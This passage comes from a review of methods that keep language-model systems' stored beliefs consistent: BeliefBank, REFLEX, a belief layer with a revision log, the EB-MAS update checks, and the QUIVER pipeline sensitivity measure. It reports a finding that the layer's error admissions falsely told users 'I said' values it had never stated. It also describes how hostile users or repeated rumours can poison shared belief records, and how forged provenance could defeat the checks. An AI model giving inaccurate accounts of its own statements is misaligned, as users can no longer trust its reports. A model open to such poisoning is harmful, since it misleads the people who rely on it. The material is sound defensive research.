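With four entries, rejecting the policy carries the lowest total penalty because two weak hints together outweigh the airline's own rule. The system therefore ends up with the wrong belief, yet the result scores a perfect 1 on BeliefBank's measure of consistency. The correct choice, rejecting late claims, scores only 0.33 because it breaks two of the three rules that apply.

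A shared record makes this kind of mistake worse, because every component then works from the false entry. The answerer would tell passengers that they can claim late, the suggester would ask about documents for a claim after the trip, and the contradiction that might have alerted an engineer would be gone. The airline could protect the policy by giving it unlimited strength, so that no number of hints could outweigh it. But then no evidence could correct the record if the policy page itself were wrong.

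The same thing happened in BeliefBank. The model correctly believed that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this. Several weak rules suggested that a rat is a cat because it has a tail and catches mice, and together they outweighed a strong rule suggesting that it is not.

Overall, though, the solver helped. Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on simple statements about animals and plants, using 2,612 rules. Consistency rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy, measured by F1, which penalises both accepting false statements and rejecting true ones, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. It reached 86.6 when the system also gave the model related beliefs along with each new question.

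These reminders can also spread errors. After the system stored the false belief that a poodle is not a mammal, a reminder of that belief made the model reverse its earlier answer that a poodle is a dog.

The solver improved accuracy because the model's mistakes were mostly false statements that it accepted. The model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". This works when true beliefs support one another and errors are isolated, but in a pipeline a single lost detail can lead several components to make matching mistakes.

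### Rules that the model writes

BeliefBank's rules came from a public database of common knowledge, and people checked them by hand. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, in which the model writes the rules itself. For each possible answer to a question, the model gives reasons that would together imply it, then reasons for those reasons. The system adds the opposite of every statement and asks the model separately whether it believes each statement and each inference. A solver then finds the consistent set with the lowest total penalty. Each question involves more than 350 statements and rules on average.

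In one example, the model accepted that giraffes and spiders both give live birth, and was more confident about spiders. But it also accepted the statement that spiders do *not* give live birth. The solver resolved the contradiction by rejecting live birth for spiders, which left giraffes, the right answer.

REFLEX made the model's beliefs more consistent without making its answers noticeably more accurate:

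| Set of questions | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

People had checked BeliefBank's rules, which is probably one reason it improved accuracy and REFLEX didn't, although the models and questions also differed. A model that writes its own rules can make the same mistake in a rule as in an answer.

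Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of REFLEX's wrong answers. In about 30% of them, the model failed to produce an important rule. For instance, it concluded that a person can't survive losing a lung because it lacked the rule that people can live with one. In another 30%, the solver left a false belief in place, either because the model's confidence in it was high or because the model had too little evidence against it. Bad rules caused about 10%. In one case, the model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, reasoning that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement.

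In REFLEX, the record determines the answer because the system takes its final answer from the repaired set of beliefs. The record therefore explains why the whole system answered as it did, but not how the language model inside it reached its original beliefs. If a refund assistant only added the record to the answerer's prompt, the record might not determine the answer, since the answerer could rely on its training or on another document instead.

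Two other systems from 2022, ConCoRD and maieutic prompting, also used a solver to reconcile a model's answers. All this work dealt with a single model, and REFLEX built a new set of beliefs for every question. Later work, including two proposals from autumn 2026, deals with persistent memories and when an agent may change them.

### Tags, corrections and a revision log

Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, describes a layer of software around a language model that stores beliefs across conversations. Each stored claim has a confidence and a tag showing where it came from. The software assigns the tag according to the step that produced the claim, so the model doesn't have to judge its own sources. The tag and the confidence together determine how strongly the system may word the claim:

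| Source of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Decline to answer | Tentative | Assert |
| A retrieved document | Tentative | Fairly confident | Assert |
| An inference | Decline to answer | Tentative | Fairly confident |
| The user | Tentative | Fairly confident | Fairly confident |

If the refund assistant used this table, it could assert the rule from the policy page at a confidence of 0.8. If a component had inferred "the airline pays late claims" from the forum post, the assistant would have to hedge that claim even at the same confidence. The tags would preserve some of the doubt that summaries lose, as long as every component passed them on.

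The layer also accepts a user's correction to a stored belief only if its confidence in that belief is below 0.75 or a retrieved document supports the correction. It records every accepted or rejected correction in a revision log, and it can admit an error to the user only if the log contains a matching change.

Suppose a passenger insists that the airline accepts late claims. If the record contains the opposite belief with a confidence of 0.9, the layer rejects the correction unless a document supports it. If the confidence is 0.6, the layer accepts the correction even if the policy page contradicts it. The new belief then enters the record with a confidence of 0.85, so the next passenger who tries to restore the correct rule will need a supporting document. Cochinescu acknowledges that a hostile user could rewrite any weakly held belief. The risk would be greater if many users shared one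 record.

The layer also accepts any correction about something that isn't yet in the record, which raises its acceptance rates in tests. In 120 simulated conversations about the capitals and continents of 60 countries, it accepted 87.5% of true corrections and 42.0% of false ones, but many of these concerned facts it hadn't stored. When a correction contradicted a stored belief, the layer accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones. The difference is real, but it depends on how many of the facts the document store covers and how up to date the store is.

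The layer reduced the share of confident false answers from 8.7% to 1.8%, but it also reduced the share of questions the system answered from 92.5% to 83.3%. The source tags contributed little. Without them, the share of confident false answers was 3.1%, which is 1.3 points higher and less than the two-point difference Cochinescu had set as the target.

The measure of confidence mattered more. When the layer used the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, a correct answer received stronger wording than an incorrect one only 41% of the time (counting ties as half), below the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 66% when the layer asked the model the same question several times and measured how often the answers agreed. Sixty facts are too few to be sure that either figure differs from chance.

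All 42 changes that the layer marked as acknowledged had a matching entry in the log, as the design guarantees. But the log records what the system believed, not what it told the user, so a matching entry doesn't make the wording of an admission true. The layer's message tells the user "I said" the old value, yet in 10 of the 31 cases where it displayed this message, it had only stored that value and hadn't stated it earlier in the conversation.

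Cochinescu tested the layer with one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the results don't show how several components would share such a record.

### Checking each update before storing it

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter checks. In its Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS), each agent has a network of beliefs. Every belief has a strength, an uncertainty, a list of evidence, a source reliability rating, and a score for how easily someone could manipulate it. A language model can propose a change to this network, but separate software decides whether to store it.

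The software traces each piece of evidence to its origin, so that several reports based on one forum post don't count as several sources. It then gives the evidence an overall quality score, Q, from 0 to 1. If Q is below a minimum, the software doesn't store the change. Otherwise, the largest permitted change in the strength of a belief is

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

Here u is the uncertainty about the claim, r measures signs of manipulation such as urgency or appeals to authority, and η sets the overall scale. If a proposed change is larger than B, the software reduces it to B. It can also hold a proposal for further checks or reject it.

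For example, let η be 1 and u be 0.5. Suppose the forum post has a Q of 0.3, just above the minimum, and an r of 0.2. A component proposes to raise the strength of "the airline accepts late claims" by 0.6, but the limit is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.12. The policy page, with a Q of 0.9 and an r of 0, could lower the strength by up to 0.45.

Five repetitions of the rumour could still add up to 0.6, so EB-MAS also compares the total change in a belief with all the evidence for it. This check and the tracing of origins address the problem in the solver example, where weak hints together outweighed a good source.

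The formula's limit on belief changes gets smaller as uncertainty grows, so a system that is completely unsure about a claim can't change its belief at all. This is hard to justify, because good evidence should normally have the most effect on someone who is unsure.

In the best test of EB-MAS, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini received a series of updates over four rounds. Some came from sources with a shared origin, repeated the same unsupported claim, or gradually changed what a trusted source had said. The agent first decided whether to accept each update, and the defence then decided whether to store it.

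| Defence | Unsafe updates stored (out of 240) | Sound updates blocked (out of 219) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of trusted sources | 24 | 0 |
| Trained classifier | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without checks on shared origins and total change | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

The checks on shared origins and total change accounted for the entire benefit. The researchers matched the attacks and the sound updates on the amount of apparent evidence and the stated reliability of their sources, so other scores could hardly be used to distinguish them. Because the researchers also built the attacks around the weaknesses these two checks address, a perfect result is less surprising. The test didn't include forged information about sources, which could defeat both checks.

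In another test, EB-MAS screened a model's responses to 1,013 deceptive requests. It reduced the share of unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. A simpler defence, in which a language model made the decision, let unsafe responses through in 3.7% of the deceptive cases but blocked 25.1% of harmless ones. The test covered individual responses, so it is weak evidence about how well a record stays accurate over time.

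Much of EB-MAS is still a proposal. Li and colleagues describe a way to discount agreement among agents when it comes from a single cluster or shows signs of coordination. They ran simulations with assumed probabilities, but their tests with real models didn't involve a population of agents exchanging beliefs. Neither they nor Cochinescu tested a record shared by a rewriter, a retriever, an answerer and a suggester. Han and Zhang's blackboard is shared, but it has no comparable rules for deciding what to accept.

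### Following a small change through a pipeline

Developers can also check how components affect one another without giving them a shared record. Kotawala's residual does this for probabilities, provided someone supplies the logical relations between the questions. The method in *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) doesn't need these relations. It compares two runs of a pipeline and measures how a difference in one component's output affects the next component.

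The measure of difference depends on the type of output. For a category, such as "complaint" or "question", the distance is 0 if the two outputs match and 1 if they don't. For sets of documents, it is the share of all the documents that appear in only one set. For text, it depends on the similarity of vectors that represent the two passages. The sensitivity of component j to component i is then

σ_ij = average of (change in j's output ÷ change in i's output)

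A connection amplifies changes on average if its value is above 1 and reduces them if it is below 1. Suppose the refund assistant's rewriter produces two queries that are a distance of 0.2 apart. One retrieves the policy page and the refund form, while the other retrieves only the form. The two sets of documents are 0.5 apart, so the ratio is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If the replies then differ by 0.1, the ratio for the next step is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The product of the two ratios is 0.5, so the whole path halves the original change.

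Nilayam and Nayak applied QUIVER to two business assistants in use and a public question-answering pipeline. How much changes grew or shrank between components varied greatly. In one business assistant, the connection from a planning model to the component that ranks documents amplified changes ninefold on average, while the connection from the ranking to the written answer reduced them to about a third. In the public pipeline, changes to the first search query grew about threefold by the second query, but the last step reduced them sharply.

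In the other business assistant, the connection from the rewriter to the retriever had an average sensitivity of 1.13 but a median of 0.65. Most changes shrank, while a few grew several times over because a single different word in the query brought in different documents. Because an average can hide such differences, QUIVER also measures how much more often a component's output changes when the previous component's output has changed. For this connection the difference was 99 percentage points, so almost any change to the query changed the documents.

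Small changes can also send a pipeline down a different path, for example by making it search again instead of answering. When Nilayam and Nayak repeated the same inputs with fixed settings, the path changed in 12.9% of comparisons. When they replaced the rewriter's prompt with another version, it changed in 37.5%. The second figure comes from 115 questions on which the pipeline was already close to switching paths, so the increase is probably smaller for ordinary questions.

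In some of these cases, QUIVER measured little change in the planner's output (a distance of about 0.01), even though one category in it had flipped and sent the system down another path. A small distance can hide an important change in text too, since "you can claim after your trip" and "you can't claim after your trip" share almost all their words.

### Components that pass their own tests

Testing each component separately can miss these failures because the test inputs may differ from what the component receives in use. A developer might test the answerer on carefully written questions, for example, when in use it receives the rewriter's output. Nilayam and Nayak compared the actual outputs of the components in one business assistant with the ideal outputs used for testing. The average distance was 0.05 for the component that classifies messages but 0.65 for the rewriter, so good results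 on ideal rewrites would be poor evidence of how later components perform on the actual ones.

Even with realistic inputs, a system can fail while each component does its job correctly, as in the original refund assistant. Every component there could pass its own tests, because none of those tests would compare the reply with the user's original question.

Tests of the final reply would catch the mistake but might not show where it came from. In one of the business assistants, changing the rewriter's prompt and changing how the system classified a message altered the path at almost the same rate (37.5% and 36.5%). The first change worked by altering the retrieved documents, and the second by altering the planner's instructions directly. This difference was visible only in the intermediate outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends giving each task an identifier that stays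 with it through every handoff, so that engineers can reconstruct what happened.

QUIVER measures change and doesn't check whether an answer is correct. Like the measures of consistency across wordings, it would not detect a rewriter that always drops the timing from questions. Low sensitivity can itself be the fault, because "Can I claim before I fly?" and "Can I claim after I fly?" should lead to different answers.

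A developer needs two kinds of test to catch this. One checks that the answer stays the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, which Con-RAG's training encourages, and the other checks that the answer changes when the meaning does. For the refund assistant, the developer could ask both questions about timing and compare the text at each handoff. The first handoff where the two runs become identical shows which component lost the timing.
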